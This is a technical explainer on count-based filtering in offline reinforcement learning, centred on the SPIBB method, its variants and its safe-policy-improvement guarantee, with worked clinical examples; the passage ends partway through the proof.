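# Count-based filtering in offline reinforcement learning: SPIBB and the role of the behaviour policy

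## Why is it risky to learn from rarely tried actions?

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past decisions and their results to train a computer program to make a series of decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error: the program acts, observes the outcome and adjusts. The offline kind, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, involves no new trials, so it suits work where trials are slow or dangerous. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear and a bad update could remain in use throughout.

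The record usually comes from whoever already does the job, such as a clinic's doctors or a company's existing software. They take some actions every day and others almost never, so the record contains very few examples of the rare ones. Count-based filtering lets a new policy depart from the old one only on actions that the record contains often enough. The best-known method of this kind is SPIBB, short for "Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping", the title of a paper by Laroche and colleagues.

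### States, actions, values and counts

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner takes an *action* $a$ in the current *state* $s$ and receives a numerical *reward*, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps adds about 0.60 to the return.

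Two functions measure how good a policy is. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of a learner that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. They depend on each other:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the mean reward. The performance of a policy, $\rho(\pi)$, is its value in the starting state. Anyone who knew $P$ and $R$ could find the best policy by computing values backwards from later states to earlier ones.

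The offline learner knows neither. It has a *dataset*, a list of recorded transitions that each hold a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$ is the policy that chose the recorded actions, and the *state-action count* $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ was the one taken in state $s$. From the counts follows the *estimated model*, which simply treats observed frequencies as probabilities:

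$$\hat P(s'|s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}, \qquad \hat R(s,a) = \text{mean recorded reward after } (s,a).$$

The obvious next step is to treat the estimated model as the real world and compute the best policy in it, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) notes that classical batch methods all converge to this policy when the number of states is finite, so switching from one method to another doesn't help if the policy is bad.

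### Two lucky trials

Suppose a clinic has two treatments for the same complaint. Treatment A works for 70% of patients and treatment B for 30%, but nobody knows these success rates. The clinic's records cover 100 patients who received A and 2 who received B. A success counts as a reward of 1 and a failure as 0.

The estimate for A will be close to 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05. The estimate for B can take only three values.

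| Result of B's two trials | Probability | Estimated success rate of B | Basic RL picks | True success rate of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 9% | 1.0 | B | 0.30 |
| One succeeds | 42% | 0.5 | A | 0.70 |
| Neither succeeds | 49% | 0.0 | A | 0.70 |

So in 9% of possible datasets (0.3 × 0.3) the new policy gives every patient the worse treatment. The errors do not cancel out, because bad luck in B's trials leaves A as the choice, which is already correct, while good luck in both trials switches the choice to B. Averaged over datasets, the chosen treatment has an estimated success rate of 0.727 and a true one of 0.664. The doctors, who gave A to 100 patients out of 102, were getting 0.692, so on average the new policy does worse than they did.

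If the doctors had also given B to 100 patients, the chance of B coming out ahead would be below one in a million. The risk comes from comparing a well-measured average with a barely measured one as if both were equally reliable. It also grows with the number of decisions. If ten separate decisions each include a bad option that was tried only twice, the chance that at least one of those options looks perfect is 61%. With fifty decisions, it is over 99%.

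More data of the same kind may not fix this, even in *bandits*, which are decision problems with a single state. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, asked why picking the option with the best observed average fails. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can build cases where the resulting loss never vanishes, however large the sample. This could happen if the behaviour policy's chance of choosing B falls as the record grows, because the number of B trials can then stay around two forever. The usual remedy for bandits is to compare cautious lower estimates instead of averages, which marks down options with few trials.

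Laroche and colleagues found that Basic RL sometimes failed even on very large datasets from a toy world with 25 states and 4 actions. Their explanation is that the behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that certain state-action pairs appeared only once or twice, and the computed policies then exploited "chimaeras", their term for opportunities that existed only in the estimated model.

### How the error travels

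With a single decision, a bad estimate affects only that decision, but in a sequence the error spreads to earlier states, because their values are calculated from the values of the states that follow.

Suppose the choice between A and B comes two steps after a patient's first visit. At the first visit, the doctor can prescribe a well-tested drug with a value of 0.80 or refer the patient to the specialist who chooses between A and B. If the specialist uses A, referral has a value of $0.95^2 \times 0.70 = 0.63$, so the drug is the right choice. But if both of B's trials succeed, the specialist's best option has a value of 1.0 in the estimated model, and referral has a value of $0.95^2 \times 1.0 = 0.90$, which is higher than the drug's. Basic RL's policy is then to refer every patient and have the specialist prescribe B, which has a true value of $0.95^2 \times 0.30 = 0.27$ instead of the drug's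 0.80.

The first-visit decision may rest on data from thousands of patients, and every frequency recorded there may be accurate, so the counts for that state alone would not reveal the problem. Optimisation also makes the error matter more. The doctors used B about once in fifty cases, so a wrong estimate for B hardly affected them, but the new policy uses B every time and sends extra patients towards it. An online learner would soon observe the failures and correct the estimate. An offline learner cannot do this until somebody deploys the policy.

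Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, put a limit on the total damage. Let $e(s,a)$ be a bound on the error in the estimated transition probabilities of a pair, summed over all next states, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. Then the best policy in the estimated model falls short of the truly best policy by at most

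$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_{s,a}\, e(s,a).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 400. The maximum runs over every pair, so the least-tried action in the whole problem determines the limit. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for $e$ that shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving the error takes four times the data. For 25 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, their formula gives an error of about 0.71 after 100 trials and about 5 after 2 trials. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the figure for 2 trials provides no information. According to Simão and colleagues, the smallest count is almost always zero, even in very small tasks.

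The formula gives a worst case, and a policy can do much better than that. But Petrik and colleagues stress that the policy isn't guaranteed even to match the one already in use. In their simulation of customers moving through a website, a policy planned in the estimated model could do significantly worse than the existing one, especially with few samples.

### What counts as safe

Much of the work on this problem has settled for a modest goal: the new policy should be no worse than the one in use. The name for the policy in use is the *baseline*, which here is the same as the behaviour policy. A method achieves *safe policy improvement* if

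$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

with both performances measured in the real environment. The number $\zeta$ is the shortfall that the user will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of a bigger one. (Petrik and colleagues use the letter $\zeta$ for something else, a guaranteed gain over the baseline, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers side by side.)

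The definition limits how often a new policy may fall more than $\zeta$ below the baseline, but not how far below it may fall. In the clinic example, the baseline performs at 0.692, so with $\zeta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the new policy has to reach 0.642 for at least 95% of datasets. In the single-decision version, Basic RL does this for 91% of datasets and fails. Relaxing $\delta$ to 0.10 makes it pass, even though its failures are exactly as bad as before.

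For that reason experimenters also report the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. The X%-CVaR is the mean performance over the worst X% of runs, where a run means drawing a fresh dataset, training a policy on it and measuring that policy. A method with a respectable mean can still have a very poor CVaR. Basic RL in the clinic has a mean of 0.664, a 10%-CVaR of 0.34 and a 1%-CVaR of 0.30. Each run contributes an expected return, so CVaR here reflects variation between datasets. Elsewhere in the field it often describes chance within a single episode under a known model, such as one patient's bad reaction. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction between uncertainty about the model and chance within the system in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

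Part of the reason for not seeking the best policy outright is institutional. Petrik and colleagues describe a product or hospital manager who will not allow an untested strategy without some assurance about how it compares with the present one. The manager's real alternative is to keep the present policy, whose results are familiar.

Untried actions also create a statistical problem, because certifying that a policy is close to the best requires ruling out every rival, including those that depend on actions nobody tried. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) find that a naive method may need a dataset that is informative about the value of every policy to guarantee a near-optimal one. Comparing a policy with the baseline requires less, since the data came from the baseline and therefore cover what it usually does. Buckman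 and colleagues propose choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world, which can work well without such complete data.

Copying the baseline satisfies the definition of safe policy improvement with $\zeta = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, but improves nothing. If the baseline is poor, the guarantee is weak because it allows the new policy to be just as poor. Safe policy improvement is therefore useful only as a constraint, combined with another objective that improves the policy.

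### Earlier attempts

The probabilistic form of the definition goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. They started from the observation that strategies often perform quite differently from what their designers expected, because the designers had to estimate the model. Their *percentile criterion* looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return $y$, where the guarantee must hold for all but a share $\delta$ of the models that are plausible given the data:

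$$\max_{\pi,\, y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_{M}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\rho(\pi, M)$ is the return of $\pi$ if $M$ is the true model. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) explain that $\delta = 0$ maximises the worst-case return and $\delta = 0.5$ the median. Laroche and colleagues start from a variant that includes the baseline. It maximises average performance over plausible models, subject to the safe-improvement condition above.

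The percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists one exception from Delage and Mannor's work, where the transitions are known and the uncertainty in the rewards is Gaussian.

*Robust MDPs* guard against errors in the estimated model by using a set of models around it, wide enough to contain the true model with high probability. The method selects the policy with the highest worst-case return over the set. If the set contains the true model, this worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's real return. The computation is tractable when the set allows a separate margin of error for each state-action pair.

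Planning for the worst model in a set of plausible ones makes policies cautious, sometimes very cautious. Lobo and colleagues give a small example in which one action has three possible outcomes. Two have a reward of 0.25, and the third, with a probability of about 4%, has a reward of −1. At 80% confidence, the worst model in a standard set raises the probability of the bad outcome to 18%, so the guaranteed return is only 0.025. Applying the percentile criterion directly gives 0.17. They also find that the usual sets can grow considerably with the number of states, so policies tend to be more cautious in larger problems.

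Petrik and colleagues noticed that comparing two policies adds to the excess caution. The standard test accepts a new policy if its worst-case return beats the baseline's *best*-case return. In their example, the new policy earns 1 and the baseline earns 0 in a state that the data describe precisely. Both policies then take the same action in an uncertain state, which yields either +10 or −10. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10, so the test rejects the new policy, even though it is better by 1 whichever reward the action yields. The test would also reject the baseline if it were compared with itself, because its worst case of −10 is below its best case of +10.

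Their solution was to compare both policies inside the same model and maximise the worst-case difference:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \Xi} \big(\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_b, M)\big),$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of plausible models. In the example this difference is 1 and the better policy wins. Because the baseline itself scores zero, the solution is never worse than the baseline as long as the true model lies in $\Xi$. This is *regret against the baseline*, and it matches the intuition that shared uncertainty should drop out of a comparison.

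It is also NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues proved that even finding the worst-case difference between one fixed policy and the baseline is NP-hard. The worst case must be a single model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and these requirements conflict where the two policies pass through the same states. Simão and colleagues report that Xu and Mannor ran into the same kind of obstacle when they measured regret against the best policy instead of the baseline.

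The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under the baseline's own actions are known exactly. Petrik and colleagues built an approximate algorithm on that assumption, reasoning that the baseline usually generated the data, so the data should cover its actions well. This is reasonable for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline gives every action some probability, the algorithm treats every transition as known exactly, including the rare ones, and reduces to Basic RL.

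SPIBB is still meant to improve on the baseline, but it does not solve the worst-case problem exactly. Laroche and colleagues were inspired by the "knows what it knows" framework of Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in which a learner must either answer accurately or return "I don't know". SPIBB instead falls back on the baseline wherever the count is too low. Laroche and colleagues concede that the resulting policy is not optimal by the robust criterion, but computing it takes about as long as planning in the estimated model.

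## How does SPIBB decide which actions may change?

SPIBB lets the new policy change an action's probability in a given state only if the dataset contains at least $N_\wedge$ examples of that action in that state. Otherwise, the new policy copies the baseline's probability. The user chooses the *count threshold* $N_\wedge$ in advance. "Bootstrapping" in the method's name refers to this copying, not to the statistical resampling technique called the bootstrap.

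*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) divides the field into methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions and methods that limit which policies the learner may choose from. SPIBB limits the policies and does not change the estimated values. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) calls SPIBB one of the most commonly used methods for safe policy improvement.

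### The allowed policies

A *rare pair* is a state-action pair whose count is below the threshold. The SPIBB papers call the set of rare pairs the *bootstrapped set*:

$$\mathcal{B} = \{(s,a) : n(s,a) < N_\wedge\}.$$

The allowed policies are those that agree with the baseline on every rare pair:

$$\Pi_b = \{\pi : \pi(a|s) = \pi_b(a|s) \ \text{ for all } (s,a) \in \mathcal{B}\}.$$

Among these, SPIBB looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the estimated model $\hat M$:

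$$\pi_{\text{SPIBB}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_b}\, \rho(\pi, \hat M).$$

Laroche and colleagues call this version $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, after the set it searches.

SPIBB judges whether a state-action pair is rare by its count in the data, not by how likely the baseline is to take the action. If the baseline takes an action 1% of the time in a state that appears 10,000 times, the data contain about 100 examples of that pair, which is plenty. There are only about two examples of an action that the baseline takes half the time in a state that appears four times.

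SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for each rare action. If the baseline takes a rare action 5% of the time, so does the new policy. SPIBB can move probability only among well-observed actions, so it can change the policy only in states with at least two of them.

In the clinic with 100 patients on treatment A and 2 on treatment B, a threshold of 5 makes B rare and leaves A as the only well-observed action, so SPIBB changes nothing. The new policy performs the same as the doctors, at 0.692, whatever the results of B's two trials. In 9% of datasets, Basic RL gave everyone the worse treatment. SPIBB avoids this, but it also misses the small gain, from 0.692 to 0.70, that dropping B would have brought.

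### A state with four actions

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with a state that has four actions, with estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first and fourth actions are rare.

| Action | Estimated value | Rare? | Baseline | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB | Unrestricted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
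| 4 | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Estimated value of the state** | | | **2.6** | **3.0** | **3.2** | **4.0** |

$\Pi_b$-SPIBB first copies the baseline's probabilities for the rare actions, 0.1 and 0.2. That leaves 0.7, the sum of what the baseline gave to the second and third actions. The third has the higher estimated value of the two, so it receives all of the 0.7 and the second receives nothing. The bottom row weights each action's estimated value by its probability, which for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB gives

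$$0.1 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4 = 3.0.$$

Basic RL would put all the probability on the fourth action, for an estimated value of 4.0. The fourth action may well be the best, but its estimate comes from too few examples to justify taking it more often than the behaviour policy does. The variant $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB also doesn't take it more often, but it can stop taking the first action.

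### From one state to a whole policy

The four estimated values depend on what the policy does in later states, so they change when the policy changes there. SPIBB therefore alternates between estimating values and improving the policy, a standard procedure called *policy iteration*:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state, and mark every pair with $n(s,a) < N_\wedge$ as rare.
2. Build the estimated model.
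3. Start with $\pi = \pi_b$.
4. Compute $Q^\pi(s,a)$ in the estimated model for every pair.
5. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every rare action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest $Q^\pi$, and none to the other well-observed actions. If there are no well-observed actions, keep the baseline.
6. If the values have changed since the last round, go back to step 4 with the new policy. Otherwise stop.

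For a fixed policy, step 4 requires solving a system of linear equations. The published code, *spibb.py*, solves it exactly, with one unknown for each state-action pair, so a world with 25 states and 4 actions gives 100 unknowns. The code stops when the values change by less than a billionth between rounds. Step 5 takes time proportional to the number of actions in each state, which adds negligible time to ordinary policy iteration.

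Laroche and colleagues prove that the loop ends at the best allowed policy in the estimated model. The restriction applies to each state separately, so the improvement step can treat states one at a time, as in ordinary planning. Because the baseline is itself an allowed policy, the result is never worse than the baseline in the estimated model. The method's safety theorem addresses how the two compare in the real environment.

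The restriction applies to the computation of values as well as the final choice of actions, which keeps errors from spreading to earlier states. In the referral example, two lucky trials of B led Basic RL to value a referral at 0.90 and send everyone to the specialist instead of prescribing the drug worth 0.80. Under SPIBB, the specialist still gives B to only 2% of patients. If A's estimate is exactly 0.70, the specialist's estimated value is $0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 1.0 \approx 0.71$, and a referral is worth $0.95^2 \times 0.71 \approx 0.64$, so the drug remains the better choice. Computing the values without the restriction and filtering only the final choice of actions would have stopped the specialist from switching to B, but would still have sent every patient to the specialist.

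One round may not be enough. Suppose the specialist in the example also has a well-tested treatment C that works for 95% of patients, and currently gives A and C to 49% of patients each and B to the remaining 2%. A referral is then worth about 0.75, still less than the drug. In the first round, SPIBB moves the specialist's patients from A to C, but the first-visit doctor keeps prescribing the drug because the value of a referral is still based on the specialist's old habits. The second evaluation raises that value to about 0.86, so the doctor switches to referring patients. The third round changes nothing, so the loop stops.

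SPIBB keeps the specialist's probability of giving B at 2%, but it does not limit how many patients reach the specialist. If the clinic used to refer one patient in ten and now refers everyone, the share of all patients who receive B rises from 0.2% to 2%. A rare action can therefore become ten times as common overall without breaking SPIBB's rule.

The estimated model needs a convention for state-action pairs that never occur in the data, because their observed frequencies would be zero divided by zero. These pairs count as rare under any threshold of 1 or more, so SPIBB's rule sets how often to take them, but the data can't be used to estimate their value. Engelen and colleagues disable such actions in the estimated model. For Basic RL, Laroche and colleagues assumed the lowest possible value, after finding that assuming the highest drew the policy to every unknown action and gave awful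 results. *spibb.py* also has an option, for use after training, that makes the policy follow the baseline for the rest of the episode once it takes an action for which the model has no transitions.

The same procedure works with other kinds of baseline. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses it on recorded play to compute a player's reply to its opponents in a game. The baseline is the player's current mixture of strategies, and the counts cover that player's own actions. The paper claims that the fallback guarantees performance no lower than the baseline's. This is a stronger guarantee than safe policy improvement, which allows a shortfall of up to $\zeta$.

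### Letting the policy drop rare actions

$\Pi_b$-SPIBB keeps taking a rare action even when all the available evidence is against it. The variant $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB relaxes this by replacing the equality with an upper limit:

$$\Pi_{\le b} = \{\pi : \pi(a|s) \le \pi_b(a|s) \ \text{ for all } (s,a) \in \mathcal{B}\}.$$

The new policy may take a rare action less often than the baseline, or never, but not more often. Only the improvement step changes. In each state, the algorithm ranks the actions by estimated value and assigns probability from the top down. Each rare action it reaches receives its baseline probability. The first well-observed action receives all the remaining probability, and the actions below it receive none. In the four-action state, the fourth action ranks first and gets 0.2, the third gets the remaining 0.8, and the other two get zero.

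In the clinic, this variant can lower B's probability, which $\Pi_b$-SPIBB could not do. If at least one of B's two trials fails, B ranks below A and its probability drops from 2% to zero, so the policy's performance is 0.70. If both succeed, B ranks first but its probability cannot rise above 2%, so performance stays at 0.692. The average over datasets is 0.699, compared with 0.692 for the doctors and 0.664 for Basic RL.

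Laroche and colleagues prove that this variant also converges, but their proof of safety no longer applies, so Scholl and colleagues call it a heuristic relaxation. Dropping a rare action means trusting a poor estimate, just as taking it more often does. The four-action state illustrates this risk if one of the rare actions has a true value far from its estimate.

| True values of the four actions | Baseline | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB | Unrestricted choice |
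|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (as estimated) | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, **0** | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| **10**, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

$\Pi_b$-SPIBB gains 0.4 over the baseline in every row. It takes the rare actions as often as the baseline does, so their values cancel out of the comparison and the gain depends only on the two well-observed actions. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB does better when the first action is as bad as it looks. When that action is actually worth 10, the variant drops it and ends up 0.3 below the baseline. Such an action could be an emergency measure that is seldom needed and happened to go badly the few times it was in the data.

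With many steps the cancellation is less simple, because the new policy may reach some states more often than the baseline did. Laroche and colleagues handle this in their proof by treating a well-observed action and any rare actions that follow it as one longer step. Because the baseline produced the data, the records reflect where such a step leads when the rare actions occur at the baseline's rates. A policy in $\Pi_{\le b}$ changes those rates, so the records no longer describe the step it takes.

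The variant still does well in practice. Laroche and colleagues explain that a competent baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action it seldom takes is probably a poor one, and dropping it is more often right than wrong. They suggest the variant may be less suitable when the learner collects new data after each update, because it may then be better to keep exploring the rare pairs. A policy that has dropped an action will collect no more examples of it, so an early mistake could become permanent.

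### Learning the values without a model

The loop above builds a table of transition frequencies. *Model-free* methods skip the table and adjust their value estimates directly from the recorded transitions. For each transition $j$, which consists of a state, an action, a reward $r_j$ and a next state $s'_j$, they compute a *target* and move $Q(s,a)$ towards it. In ordinary Q-learning the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The target for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB is

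$$y_j = r_j \;+\; \gamma \sum_{a' \text{ rare}} \pi_b(a'|s'_j)\, Q(s'_j,a') \;+\; \gamma \Big(\sum_{a' \text{ not rare}} \pi_b(a'|s'_j)\Big) \max_{a' \text{ not rare}} Q(s'_j,a').$$

The first term is the recorded reward. The second is the contribution of the rare actions in the next state, which the policy takes with the same probabilities as the baseline, whatever their values. In the third term, the bracket is the total probability that the baseline gives to well-observed actions, and the maximum is the value of the best of these actions, to which the policy moves all of that probability.

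Suppose the four-action state is the next state, the reward is zero and $\gamma = 0.95$. The rare actions contribute $0.95 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4) = 0.855$ and the well-observed ones contribute $0.95 \times 0.7 \times 3 = 1.995$. The target is their sum, 2.85, which equals the 3.0 from the table discounted by one step. Ordinary Q-learning would set the target to $0.95 \times 4 = 3.8$ and pass the doubtful estimate of the fourth action back to the previous state.

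Laroche and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states, these targets have exactly one stable solution, which equals the values from the model-based loop. The two match because averaging the targets over all recorded transitions from a state-action pair weights each next state by how often it followed, and those frequencies are the estimated model's probabilities. The model-free form matters mainly for large problems, where a neural network replaces the table of values, as in SPIBB-DQN. The baseline's probabilities appear in every target, so the learner needs them throughout training, not only when it finally chooses actions.

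### What the threshold changes

If the threshold is zero, no count can fall below it, so no pair is rare. Every policy is then allowed, the target becomes the ordinary Q-learning target, and SPIBB becomes Basic RL. With a threshold above the largest count in the dataset, every pair is rare and only the baseline policy is allowed.

The four-action state illustrates the cases in between. Suppose the data contain 50 visits to it, split in exactly the baseline's proportions, giving the actions 5, 20, 15 and 10 examples. If the estimated values stay at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the result depends on the threshold as follows.

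| Threshold | Rare actions | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | Estimated value | $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | none | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.9 | 3.7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |
| 11 to 15 | 1 and 4 | 0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2 | 3.0 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 16 to 20 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 | 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 21 or more | all | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 |

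Raising the threshold can only add rare pairs, so the set of allowed policies shrinks and the best estimated value stays the same or falls. The true value may well rise, because the policy stops relying on the least reliable estimates. The policy can also change abruptly. Raising the threshold from 10 to 11 lowers the probability of the fourth action under $\Pi_b$-SPIBB from 0.9 to 0.2. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) criticise this all-or-nothing treatment in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* and propose a gradual limit instead.

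According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), users typically treat $N_\wedge$ as a tuning parameter. Laroche and colleagues tried values from 5 to 100 in their 25-state world. They define a pair as rare if its count is *below* $N_\wedge$, whereas Scholl and colleagues and *spibb.py* also treat a pair as rare if its count equals $N_\wedge$. This difference hardly matters at a threshold of 20, but at zero the original definition lets the algorithm change the probabilities of even those actions that never occur in the data, while the code keeps them at their baseline values.

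If the threshold stays fixed while the dataset grows, every action that the baseline sometimes takes, in any state that it sometimes reaches, eventually has enough examples for SPIBB to change its probability. An action that the baseline never takes keeps a count of zero however much data arrives, so with any positive threshold SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for it, which is also zero. SPIBB can therefore change how often the policy takes the baseline's actions, but it cannot introduce new ones.

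## What does the count threshold guarantee?

Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB achieves safe policy improvement, up to a shortfall $\zeta$ that depends on the count threshold. At the thresholds people use in practice, $\zeta$ is far larger than any possible difference in performance between two policies, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee. The proof is still useful because it shows why copying the baseline on rare state-action pairs protects the policy, and why the data have to come from the baseline.

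### The theorem

The theorem covers $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, the version that keeps the baseline's probability for every rare pair. Its shortfall is

$$\zeta = 4V_{\max}\,\frac{\sqrt{2L/N_\wedge}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \Big(\rho(\pi_{\text{SPIBB}},\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\Big),$$

where $L$ stands for the logarithm of $2^{|S|+1}\,|S|\,|A|/\delta$.

(The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the root. The appendix, which contains the proof, has it inside.)

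The first part is an *error term*, which allows for mistakes in the estimated model $\hat M$. The part in brackets is the *estimated gain*, how much better the new policy does than the baseline in that model. This gain is never negative, because the baseline is an allowed policy.

With a threshold of 20, the error term is about 128 for a problem the size of Laroche and colleagues' toy world, which has 25 states and 4 actions. The table shows each quantity's value in this example and the effect of changing it with the others fixed.

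| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Changed to | New error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_\wedge$ | count threshold | 20 | 2,000 | 12.8 |
| $V_{\max}$ | upper limit on the size of any return | 1 | 20 | 2,561 |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 | 640 |
| $\lvert S\rvert$ | number of states | 25 | 100 | 225 |
| $\lvert A\rvert$ | number of actions | 4 | 40 | 134 |
| $\delta$ | tolerated chance of a bigger shortfall | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 139 |

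A stricter $\delta$ or more actions increases the error term only slightly, because both appear inside the logarithm. The number of states has a larger effect, since the logarithm of $2^{|S|}$ grows in proportion to $|S|$. The error term also grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter, 20 in this example.

The value used for $V_{\max}$ can affect the guarantee as much as any other quantity. In the toy world the only reward is a single 1 at the goal, so no return exceeds 1. Someone who knows only that each reward is at most 1 has to assume that a reward of 1 could arrive at every step, which gives $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma) = 20$.

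The estimated gain reduces $\zeta$ and can even make it negative. With an error term of 0.10 and an estimated gain of 0.15, $\zeta$ is −0.05, so with probability $1-\delta$ the new policy really is better than the baseline by at least 0.05. The gain is unknown before training, though. To plan a threshold in advance, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, set it to zero and solve for the count:

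$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

In the 25-state example, a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires about 33 million observations of every pair that SPIBB may change.

### The proof

The first step concerns a single state-action pair with $n$ observations. With enough observations, the frequencies of the next states are close to their true probabilities. An inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 makes this exact. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error over all next states is at most

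$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

for every pair at once. The factor $2^{|S|}$ is there because this total is twice the largest error for any *set* of next states, and 25 states form $2^{25}$ sets, about 34 million. The factor $|S||A|$ covers all the pairs, and the extra 2 leaves room for errors in the mean rewards.

A thousand observations give an error limit of 0.23, but twenty give 1.6, close to the largest possible error of 2.

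The limit is therefore of little use for rare pairs, yet the new policy still takes rare actions, and its value depends on what happens after them. The second step of the proof solves this by treating rare actions as part of the actions that precede them. Suppose a clinic's records contain 1,000 referrals to a specialist, who gave treatments A and C about 490 times each and treatment B about 20 times. With a threshold of 50, B is rare. Twenty trials leave a standard error of about 0.10 in B's success rate, which would matter a lot if the new policy gave B to everyone. But SPIBB keeps B at 2%, so the error changes the value of a referral by only about 0.002. The records can thus give a good estimate of a referral's value, including the occasional use of B, despite having too few trials of B to estimate its success rate well.

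Laroche and colleagues generalise this with a *semi-MDP*, a decision process in which one action can last several steps. Each longer action, called an *option*, starts with a well-observed action and then follows the baseline through any rare actions until the next well-observed one. In the four-action state from earlier, where the baseline gave the two rare actions a total probability of 0.3, an option that arrives there ends with probability 0.7 and continues with probability 0.3. Every allowed policy handles rare actions the same way, so an allowed policy is a choice between options. The rare pairs are no longer separate choices, and each remaining choice has at least $N_\wedge$ observations.

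This works only if the baseline produced the data, a requirement Laroche and colleagues state in a footnote. If the recorded specialist had given B to 30% of patients, the 1,000 records would describe a different kind of referral from the one the new policy will use.

The third step turns errors in the model into errors in value. If the rewards and transitions of every option are accurate to within $\epsilon$, then the value of any fixed allowed policy differs between the estimated model and the real environment by at most

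$$\frac{2\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

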